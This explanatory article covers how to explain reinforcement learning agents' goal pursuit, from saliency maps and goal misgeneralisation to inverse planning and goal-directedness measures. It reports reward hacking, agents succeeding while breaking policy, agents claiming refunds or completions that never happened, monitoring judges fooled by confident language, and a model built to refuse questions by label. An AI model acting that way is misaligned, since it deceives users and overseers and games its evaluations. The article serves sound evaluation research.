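# Explaining how a reinforcement learning agent pursues its goal while it acts

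## Reinforcement learning agents and what there is to explain about them

Someone who starts watching a game-playing program halfway through a game can see the score and every move, but not what the program is trying to achieve. This is especially hard to work out when the program learned the game by reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Its strategy is stored in the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) rather than in rules someone wrote, so the people who trained it may know little more about the strategy than the observer does.

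People who watch an agent act can guess wrongly about its strategy. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained a program to play Pong, the Atari table-tennis game. It beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. They then measured which parts of the picture affected its choices. While the ball was approaching, almost nothing except the program's own paddle had much influence, not even the ball. They now thought the program had learned a precise series of moves, which works because the ball and the opponent are fully predictable. Both accounts fit the program's wins, but they lead to different predictions about how it would play against a new opponent.

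### States, actions and rewards

An agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it, one after another. The state is the situation at a given moment. In many tasks the agent observes only part of the state, such as the view straight ahead in a maze. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one game, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in all or part of an episode.

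After each action the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. Training aims to increase the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from step t as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point that arrives one step later is worth 0.9, and two steps later 0.81. One can also read the discount factor as an assumption about time: at 0.9, the interaction has a one in ten chance of ending at each step.

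In a small invented example, an agent stands in a grid that contains a key, a locked door and an exit. It can move up, down, left or right.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | | | | wall | |
| Middle row | key | | agent | locked door | exit |
| Bottom row | | | | wall | |

The agent picks up the key by stepping onto its square. If the agent has the key, moving into the door opens it and puts the agent in the doorway; otherwise the agent stays where it was. The agent earns points only by reaching the exit, which gives 10 points and ends the episode. The fastest solution takes six moves: two to the left, then four to the right. The reward comes with the sixth move, so the return from the start is 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.90.

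The Q-value of an action is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it will receive if it takes that action in a given state and then follows its policy. For an agent that has learned this grid perfectly, moving left from the start has a Q-value of 5.90. Bumping into the locked door wastes one move and has a Q-value of 5.31. Going up or down wastes two moves and has a Q-value of 4.78. So the agent walks away from the door, even though it starts right beside it. Once it returns to the same square with the key, the best move is to the right, with a Q-value of 9. The best move changes because the state includes what the agent is carrying as well as where it is.

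The discount factor strongly affects Q-values, as Murphy illustrates with a one-dimensional grid. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts, so all four moves from the start of the key-and-door grid would have a Q-value of 0. With a factor of 1, all four would have a Q-value of 10, since the agent can always reach the exit eventually, and the Q-values would not help it choose a move.

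Q-learning is a common way to learn these estimates. After each move, the agent shifts its old estimate a little towards the sum of the reward it just received and γ times the best Q-value in the next state. The first time the agent reaches the exit, only the last move gains any value. On later visits, the value spreads back to the move before that, and eventually to the first step towards the key. Other agents learn a policy directly instead of choosing actions by their Q-values, and many combine a policy with an estimate of how good the current state is.

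A Q-value compresses a forecast into a single number. The figure of 5.90 doesn't show that a key or a door is involved. A smaller reward nearby, or a chance at a larger one, could have the same Q-value.

### Three questions about one run

An observer of the grid might ask whether the agent reached the exit. This is outcome evaluation, which judges an agent only by its result, such as a score, a win rate or the share of tasks it completes. The observer might also ask why the agent just moved left. One could answer by comparing Q-values (5.90 is more than 5.31) or by identifying the part of the picture that most influenced the choice, but neither answer explains what moving left is meant to achieve.

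To understand how an agent pursues its goal, an observer has to ask how its moves fit together. For example, an agent may go left, away from a door, to fetch the key it needs to open the door and reach the exit behind it. A process explanation relates an agent's successive actions, expectations and plans to its goal in this way. It also covers moves that look pointless or even harmful on their own, such as the first step away from the door.

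### Training reward and pursued goal

A process explanation has to name the agent's goal, which may not be to maximise reward. The training reward is the numerical signal that training pushes the agent to maximise. The pursued goal is the result that the agent's behaviour actually aims at. Murphy writes, as textbooks generally do, that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximises expected reward. This is a fair statement of what training is for, but it may not describe what a particular trained agent does.

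Suppose two agents have trained on the grid above. One heads for the exit and fetches the key because the door is in the way. The other heads for any key in sight and goes through the door only when there are no keys left to collect. With a single key, both make the same six moves and earn the same return, so their training scores cannot distinguish them. If a second key is placed in the bottom left corner, the first agent leaves it there, while the second makes a detour to collect it. Attributing a goal to an agent therefore means predicting what it would do if circumstances changed.

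Greydanus and colleagues deliberately built a real case of this kind. They added a row of "hint" pixels to the top of Atari frames. The pixels encoded the move an expert agent would most likely make. An agent that sees these frames can play well by following the hints while paying little attention to the game.

A separate problem arises when the training reward itself does not match what the designers wanted. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball, and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Such an agent follows its training reward closely. This is called reward hacking. An observer who sees only the odd behaviour cannot tell which of the two problems caused it.

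### Saliency maps

The best-known tool for looking inside a single decision is the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the input that most affect the agent's next action. Greydanus and colleagues compute theirs by blurring. They take one frame of the game, blur a small patch of it, and feed both versions to the network. The network produces a raw score for each possible action, and the saliency of the patch is half the squared distance between the two sets of scores:

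S = ½ ‖scores(original) − scores(blurred)‖²

If blurring the patch changes the scores a lot, the patch gets a bright colour. Repeating this for patches at every fifth pixel across the frame produces the map. Applying the same procedure to the network's estimate of how good the state is produces a second map. Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or build an attention module into the network and use the module's weights as the map.

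Such a map can mislead even about a single decision. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that an agent's Q-values reflect both how good the situation is and how good each action is in it. In the key-and-door grid, blurring the exit might lower all four Q-values by the same amount. The map would then highlight the exit even though it made no difference to the choice.

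The larger problem is that people read a strategy into the map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experimental support. The researchers then tested some such explanations by changing the game itself instead of the pixels. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel often lights up on the map. To test whether this means the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the researchers moved or mirrored the wall. The saliency did not move with the tunnel, which suggests that it depended heavily on the location.

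The test on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, is more damaging for anyone who wants to infer an agent's goals from saliency maps. The displayed score was often as salient as the character the agent controlled. Interfering with the display changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, yet the maps stayed much the same, so nearly identical maps can accompany very different behaviour. These tests cover two games and one training algorithm, so they do not establish that saliency maps always mislead. But they show, as Atrey and colleagues conclude, that a map is a source of hypotheses, each of which needs its own test. The revised account of the Pong agent could be tested directly by making the opponent move differently and seeing whether the winning shot still works.

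### From single decisions to sequences

Better maps would not remove the main limitation. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Baier, Keane and colleagues argue that methods of this type can reveal which features influenced the choice of an action, but not what the action does for the agent's longer-term aim or how the agent is prepared to deal with what follows. For the two agents in the grid, even perfectly accurate saliency maps at the start of the episode would both mark the key. One agent needs the key for the door and the other just goes for keys, but this difference lies in later states that the maps do not show.

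A program that labels photographs makes one decision per image, and identifying the features behind the label may leave little else to explain. In a sequential task, each choice depends on earlier ones and on the states it may lead to, so an explanation may need to refer to whole trajectories and key events in them. Baier and colleagues add that people are also more inclined to see such systems as agents and may expect an explanation in terms of intentions, beliefs and capabilities. That expectation makes it easy to attribute to the agent a goal it does not have.

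Single decisions have received so much attention partly because of the field's history. Developers of expert systems, the rule-based advisory programs of early AI, long considered the ability to justify a decision essential. A programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did much to shape modern work on explainable AI, and many early advances in that work concerned classifiers. Researchers in reinforcement learning then borrowed those methods. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and counted 176 works that explain a policy as a whole, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of interactions. He attributes this imbalance to the influence of classifier research.

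Work beyond those 13 also bears on how an agent goes about reaching a goal. Saulières files 31 works under single actions, but each justifies its action by the outcomes expected to follow, such as states or rewards. His policy group also includes summaries made of short clips of behaviour.

Baier and colleagues distinguish three things an explanation can be about. The first is the decision sequence and whatever led the agent to it. In the grid, that sequence is the trip to the key and back. The second is the algorithm, which here would mean describing how Q-learning propagated the value of the exit back to the first move. The third is the environment, including the agent's own model of it. An observer who does not know that the door is locked needs this explanation first. An account of goal pursuit is mainly about the decision sequence, though it often has to include parts of the other two.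 Baier and colleagues also ask when to explain, since giving an explanation can itself be one of the agent's actions.

### Post-hoc explanation and faithfulness

Some agents have a policy that a person can read directly, such as the two rules "without the key, go to the key" and "with the key, go to the door". Most agents do not, so they are usually given a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training without changing how the agent was trained. Examples include blurring-based saliency maps and simple decision trees that imitate the choices of a complicated network.

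A post-hoc explanation is separate from the policy, so the two may not match. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation matches what actually produced the behaviour. An explanation can be clear and convincing, as the story about luring the Pong opponent was, without being faithful. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) describe the usual test in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers remove the features or states that the explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops sharply. They can also remove those it treats as unimportant, which should barely change performance.

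A blurred or masked frame may be unlike any in the network's training data, which may partly explain the drop in performance. This test also checks less than a process explanation claims. If the key in the grid is hidden, an agent trying to reach the exit and an agent trying to collect keys will both do badly, so the test supports the statement "the key is critical" in both cases. Finding out which agent fetched the key in order to open the door requires changing the grid so that the two goals call for different moves, as the second key does.

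## Why success or failure does not show how a goal was pursued

Outcome evaluation needs only a criterion fixed in advance. In a simulated airline office, for example, a program may check whether the booking database is correct at the end of the episode. Nobody needs to watch the episode, so researchers can easily test an agent thousands of times. They can also compare agents that work in very different ways. The result is hard to dispute, because the database either contains the right booking or does not.

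Scoring the process usually takes a judge, often another language model, and a weak judge's scores may add nothing useful when the outcome and cost are already known. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tested this with agents that write regression tests, which detect whether a change to a program has broken something. Language-model judges scored each trajectory without being given its outcome. The paper then checked whether adding these scores to the run's outcome and cost helped to predict a further consequence of the run. Scores from four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters did not measurably improve the prediction, but scores from a 32-billion-parameter judge did.

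The drawback of outcome evaluation is that very different processes can lead to the same result, and the score then treats them as equal.

### Reaching the coin without pursuing it

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The agent starts at the far left of a level and the coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and monsters in between. The agent gets a reward only for taking the coin. The level ends when the agent takes the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on a huge number of layouts and cannot succeed by memorising one route.

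Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay against the wall at the right-hand end, so during training "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles competently. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded.

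"Go right" was itself only a hypothesis, since the agent might have been heading for the end wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times that it got there. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates how good a state is, gave its highest values to states just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to those values. So the agent's moves and its value estimates pointed to two different goals, neither of which was the coin, and none of this could be seen from its training score.

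Another of their experiments resembles the key-and-door grid of the previous section. The agent moves through a maze and collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

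More varied training often fixes the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere too.

Later work suggests that agents may need more variety in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three small grid worlds and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its stand-in call for different moves. In two of the worlds, agents trained in the standard way kept pursuing the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough. They also proved that these levels may not help if they are too rare, because training only finds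 a policy that scores within some margin of the best possible. If the share of these levels is smaller than that margin (with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1), an agent that always pursues the wrong goal can still score within it. The researchers also sought out levels where the agent earned much less than it could have and trained on those more often, which made goal misgeneralisation rarer but did not always prevent it.

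### Succeeding by breaking the rules

An agent may also reach the right result by improper means, which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*. They studied tau-bench, a benchmark in which a language-model agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or online shop. The agent can look up and change records, and it must follow a written policy. An agent that gives the customer false information about the refund rules can still pass if it leaves the database in the right state.

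Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, scores each run on four axes. Utility is the benchmark's own measure of success. Efficiency covers time, cost and redundant steps. Interaction quality covers how well the agent served the customer, for instance whether it respected stated wishes and answered every question. Procedural integrity consists of four requirements:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
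- Its statements about the policy were correct.
- It did what it told the customer it was doing.
- The prices, dates and other data it gave came from the system.

A gate then combines these checks with the outcome. Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a violation, and the gated score is the product

U′ = U × (four integrity checks) × (customer's wishes respected) × (questions answered)

where U is 1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success. A single violation makes the whole product 0, however well the agent did otherwise. Cao and colleagues applied the gate to three models:

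| Model and domain | Success rate | Gated success rate | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Between 27 and 78% of the reported successes thus involved at least one violation. In retail, Kimi overtakes Mistral when successes with violations are excluded. Reliability across repeated attempts drops further. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% without any violation, and no other model exceeded 24%.

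The models went wrong in different ways. Mistral often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds. Kimi mostly misstated or broke the policy. GPT-5 sometimes promised to take an action the customer had confirmed, then never did.

These figures depend on a language-model judge, GPT-5, which was also one of the models under test. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with it in about 94 to 95% of them. This suggests that false alarms were rare, but the review did not measure how many violations the judge missed. The gate also treats every violation as equally serious, so one wrong statement about a fee disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does. Nor can the cause be inferred from the violation alone. An agent that misquotes a rule may have misread it, or may have put finishing the task ahead of getting the rule right.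 The manual review also found faults in the benchmark that made some outcomes unreliable, including contradictory success criteria and a simulated customer that sometimes ended the conversation before the agent could act, which produced accidental successes.

Sometimes an agent breaks no rule but succeeds largely by luck. *ClawTrack* (2026) describes an agent that spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches, found the answer by chance and got full marks. Across 13,641 trials, its process scores correlated with task success at 0.47, so better processes tended to go with success, but there were many exceptions. *AgentLens* (2026) finds that lucky passes like this account for 0.5% to 23.2% of software repair cases, depending on the model.

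### Reporting a success that did not happen

When nobody can check the result directly, people may have to rely on the agent's own report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the records show otherwise. For example, an airline agent may announce a $686 refund when the database contains none.

He examined 9,876 trajectories from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, produced by eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. He searched the agents' closing messages for typical phrases and classified 36% of the failures as false successes and 44% as honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer to a person. The rest were ambiguous. A manual check of 200 cases agreed with his classification 91.5% of the time.

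False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in these cases it tended to give reasons why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share was 45 to 48% in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also inspect the state of the system. Independent checking may explain the difference, though telecom is a single domain and differs in other ways.

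Advani found the same pattern in AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps such as email and payments. Some agents there record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so he did not have to interpret their language. These agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had such a record. This figure excludes runs that stopped without a verdict and agent designs that always record success.

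Companies often use a second language model as a judge to monitor agents, and Advani tested whether such judges notice false successes. He measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. On tau2-bench, five judges with five different prompts never scored above 0.65, even when some of them also had the full task specification.

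The judges treated confident language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent said things like "successfully" or "all set", whatever had really happened. Removing the closing message helped the best judge only a little. In AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions, with no confident language. They instead treated long, complicated sequences as a sign of success, and scored no higher than 0.54 at telling false successes from honest failures.

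Simple statistical classifiers did much better, at 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. In AppWorld, much of the evidence came from how the agent acted. It had repeatedly looked things up, changed nothing, and then declared the task done. The tau2-bench classifier catches 72% of the false successes when it flags a tenth of all runs, but half of its flags are false alarms. It also loses much of its accuracy when it moves from airline to retail tasks.

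These results partly support outcome evaluation, since checking the database catches every false success, which is how Advani identified them. But the check gives the same score of 0 to an agent that admits it failed and an agent that reports a refund it never issued.

### Stopping at a means to the goal

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. It completed no more levels than an agent that had never learned to climb.

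The agent comes from a study by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents without the game's own score. An annotator saw two clips of play, each less than two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each moment of play a reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips, the model's probability that the annotator prefers the first is

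P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The agent then trained on these predicted rewards.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains how this can go wrong. People may prefer a clip because of what they expect to happen next. A character near the key looks close to success, even though it has not achieved anything yet. The formula leaves out such expectations, so the reward model assigns reward to being on the ladder itself. The agent can then collect reward at every step by staying on the top rung, whereas finishing the level ends the game and the reward.

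They show with a small example that slightly confusing a means with the goal can lead to the worst possible result. An agent moves from a waiting state to a means, then to a goal, and then back to the waiting state. The waiting state gives no reward, the means takes away 1 point per step, and the goal gives 100 points. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the waiting state at each step. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward wrongly gives 5 points for each step at the means. Under the learned reward, a full round earns about 1.03 points per step, but staying at the means earns 5. The agent therefore stays at the means, where it loses 1 point per step under the true reward.

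More generally, Marklund and colleagues describe a learned reward that, apart from its scale and starting point, equals

(1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward of a state, V is its value (the reward one can expect to follow from it) and β measures how far the two are mixed up. In the three-state example, any fixed amount of mixing, however small, leads to the worst result once the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can reach the most rewarding states only rarely, but can easily return to an unrewarding state that leads towards them. The proof itself covers only the three-state example.

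The ladder fits these conditions, but human foresight may not have been the cause. In most of the Atari experiments, a program judged the clips by the game's real score, and the human annotators were told to judge only what they could see in the clip. A model that learns from whole clips may also give credit to the moments just before a reward, because it never learns which moment earned the reward. Persistent exploitation of the reward model appeared only when Ibarz and colleagues stopped collecting new feedback, so continued correction seems to matter.

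The agent on the ladder is therefore a case of reward hacking, unlike the CoinRun agent. The agent that hoarded keys had also turned a means into a goal, but it had never received a reward for a key. Correcting the reward would help the agent on the ladder but would not change the agent that hoarded keys.

### Failing for lack of ability

An agent can also score low while pursuing the right goal. A CoinRun agent that jumps for a misplaced coin and lands in lava gets no reward, just like one that runs past the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the first case a failure of capability generalisation. Formal measures of goal-directedness, covered in the next section, are one way to tell the two cases apart.

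*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares several small web agents that have to find an item on a website and then do something with it, such as ordering it. They all succeed in 34 to 37% of tasks. But one of them, UI-TARS, is good at finding the right item and bad at carrying out the final action, while another, Fara, takes the fewest steps and sees the least of the relevant information. When UI-TARS finds the right item but fails at the last step, it most likely lacks the skill for that step. Fara may be giving up the search too early. The two agents therefore need different improvements, which cannot be inferred from their success rates.

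### What more varied tests can reveal

A defender of outcome evaluation can reply that these cases show weaknesses in particular tests, not in outcome evaluation itself. Moving the coin revealed that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing it, and that was also an outcome test. Success criteria could also cover some procedural violations, since a forbidden refund, for example, leaves a record in the database.

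Outcome tests can reveal a lot about goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek out objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, 100 times each, and recorded only which object it reached first. Scores fitted to each agent's choices, one per object, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting. The tests also showed that agents that had first learned to seek one object and then another still valued features of the first.

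Such results do not yet give a general rule about what agents will pursue. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to find a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem, which matched the colour rather than the shape, 89% of the time. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent once.

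Success rates can mislead even in a well-chosen test. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that always moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50%. The agent mostly picked up coins because they were in its way, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their own company's remedy, but the comparison with the simple program does not depend on that remedy.

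Someone also has to think of the right variation. Moving the coin could not show whether the agent was heading right or heading to the wall. Testing that required a wall the agent could get past. Abdel Sadek and colleagues automated part of the search for such variations, but their method works only if it can find or construct a level in which the two goals conflict.

An agent may also behave differently in the test than elsewhere. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model deliberately built to do this. The researchers labelled the same multiple-choice questions either A or B and taught the model two ways of responding. One was to answer questions labelled A and refuse those labelled B, and the other was the reverse. After further training on questions labelled A, the model's accuracy on those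 rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to 0% because it refused to answer them, although it still could. This case is artificial, but it shows that even an excellent score on one set of tasks may not carry over to another that differs only in its label.

Scoring each step does not necessarily solve the problem either. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the evidence for models that grade intermediate steps comes mainly from mathematics, where one can check each step on its own. That evidence does not show that these models can detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long trajectory, in which every step may look sensible in isolation.

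Finally, varied outcome tests show what an agent tends to reach over many episodes. They can establish that one of Brown and Young's agents prefers crosses to rings, but not why it turns left halfway through a particular maze. It might be taking a detour towards the cross, have mistaken something else for a cross or be lost.

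## Inferring the goal from the moves made so far

An observer who sees an agent turn left in a maze can list the places it might be heading for and ask how likely a left turn would be in each case. If a left turn is more likely for an agent going to the cross than for one going to the ring, the turn is evidence that the agent is going to the cross. The observer needs to know how the maze works but doesn't need to look inside the agent. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed this as a model of how people infer each other's intentions.

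### Updating a belief after each move

The observer starts with a prior, the probability of each candidate goal before the agent has moved. Each move then changes these probabilities according to Bayes' rule:

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) × P(move 1 | goal) × P(move 2 | goal) × …

Each factor after the prior is the probability that an agent with that goal would make that move in the state it was in. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the right-hand side for every goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

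In the key-and-door grid from the first section, suppose the observer considers two goals equally likely. If the agent is trying to reach the exit, it makes the best move 80% of the time. If it is only trying to stay in the middle row, it moves left or right with equal probability. The agent moves left twice, which gets it the key, and then moves right.

| Move | Probability if the goal is the exit | Probability if the goal is the middle row | Belief in the exit |
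|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0.50 |
| left | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| left | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| right | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

After the first move, the two products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 0.40 is 62% of their sum. Each further move multiplies the odds in favour of the exit by 1.6.

The observer can also use this belief to forecast the agent's next move, then check the forecast. After three moves, the probability that the agent will go right again is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5, or about 0.74.

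The probabilities of the moves usually come from a softmax policy, which prefers better moves but sometimes makes worse ones:

P(move | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q-value of the move for that goal)

The observer calculates these Q-values for each candidate goal from the layout of the grid, without reading anything from the agent. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the best move. Take the first move in the grid, with the Q-values from the first section. With β at 0 the agent chooses at random, so left has a probability of 0.25. With β at 1 the figure is 0.45, and with β at 3 it is 0.81. (The example keeps 0.8 for every move to make the sums easy.)

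*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses the rule for animation rather than explanation, to find movements that make a viewer see one character as helping another. The softmax policy, however, is a crude model of error. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes that it allows for random slips but not systematic mistakes.

### When two goals call for the same moves

Suppose the second candidate is the key-collecting agent from the first section. With one key in the grid, it makes the same moves as an agent seeking the exit, so every factor is the same for both candidates and the belief stays at 0.50 until the end of the episode.

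A second key in the bottom left corner changes this. The first two moves still don't help the observer distinguish the two goals, but once the agent has the first key, an exit seeker should go right and a key collector should go down. If each makes its best move 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, the probability of a move to the right is 0.8 for the exit seeker and about 0.07 for the key collector. That move raises the observer's belief that the agent is seeking the exit from 0.50 to 0.92.

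Baker and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes where an agent had to go around a wall. Two of the possible goals, A and B, lay beyond it. Their model and 16 participants gave A and B similar probabilities until the agent had passed the wall and stepped towards one of them. In another version, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the agent walked past the gap, B immediately became less likely, so an observer can also infer an agent's goal from the moves it doesn't make.

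An agent that suddenly turns back is harder to interpret. It may have made a mistake, changed its goal or reached an intermediate goal. Baker and colleagues built a model for each possibility. The model that allowed the goal to change matched people's judgements best in this experiment. It gives recent moves more weight, so it corrects wrong guesses quickly but also discounts older evidence.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

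The calculation so far needs a list of goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward function that would explain the agent's behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour that earns a given reward. Early methods assumed that the agent acts perfectly, but later ones allow for random errors, much as the softmax policy does.

Inferring the goal is difficult because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives some simple cases. If every move earns the same reward, any behaviour is optimal, including the agent's. Doubling all the rewards does not change which behaviour is optimal. Two quite different rewards may also favour the same moves in one environment, as with the exit and the keys.

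In a less obvious case, the agent in the grid gets 9 points for picking up the key, then loses 1 point on every move except the one into the exit, which scores 0. An agent maximising this reward also fetches the key and hurries to the exit, because reaching the exit ends the losses. Its return from the start is 0.9 × 9 − 0.9² − 0.9³ − 0.9⁴, or 5.90, exactly the same as when only the exit earned points.

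In general, we can construct such rewards by assigning any number to each state, then adding to the reward for each move γ times the new state's number, minus the old state's number. (Here the number is 10 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after the exit.) This doesn't change the best policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents that maximise reward while keeping their choices somewhat random. It shows that for any such policy, and any values assigned to the states, some reward function produces exactly that policy and those values. Observing a single policy in a single environment is therefore not enough to determine the reward.

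One reply is that it's often unnecessary to work out which reward is the right one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the plausible rewards may lead to the same result in a given application. For example, anyone who only wants to predict the agent's route through this grid can use either reward.

Where the difference does matter, more varied observations can reveal it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that data from agents with different discount factors, or from environments that respond differently to the same actions, can determine the reward up to a constant. Suppose the walk from the key to the exit took 20 moves and the agent valued later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. It would still fetch the key if the exit were worth 10 points, but not if picking up the key meant 9 points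 followed by 19 losses.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that, to identify a goal by experiment, an observer needs an environment with nothing hidden, an agent that maximises its utility perfectly and continues to do so in new environments, and the freedom to design those environments. They doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions.

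### How well a goal explains the behaviour

A search for the reward that best fits an agent's moves returns an answer even when the agent has no real goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) therefore ask to what extent an agent is pursuing a given goal, which they express as a utility function that scores each outcome. They define a decision as goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it optimises that function.

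They turn this into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For every level of success an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume as little as possible about how the agent works. In tasks like the grid, these are softmax policies with different values of β. The score is

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log P(move | goal, β) − log(1/n)]

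where n is the number of moves available, the sum runs over the decisions in an episode, and the average is over what the agent actually does. The second term is the accuracy of a random guess.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best available prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average log probability is −0.50. A random guess gets −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

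This is another form of the comparison in the worked example, where each move also had a probability of 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under the other. MEG measures how much evidence the agent's behaviour provides, on average, that it is pursuing the goal rather than choosing at random, so success at an easy task earns a low score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, even the best possible agents scored lower with respect to the task's reward, because more policies would have reached the target by accident.

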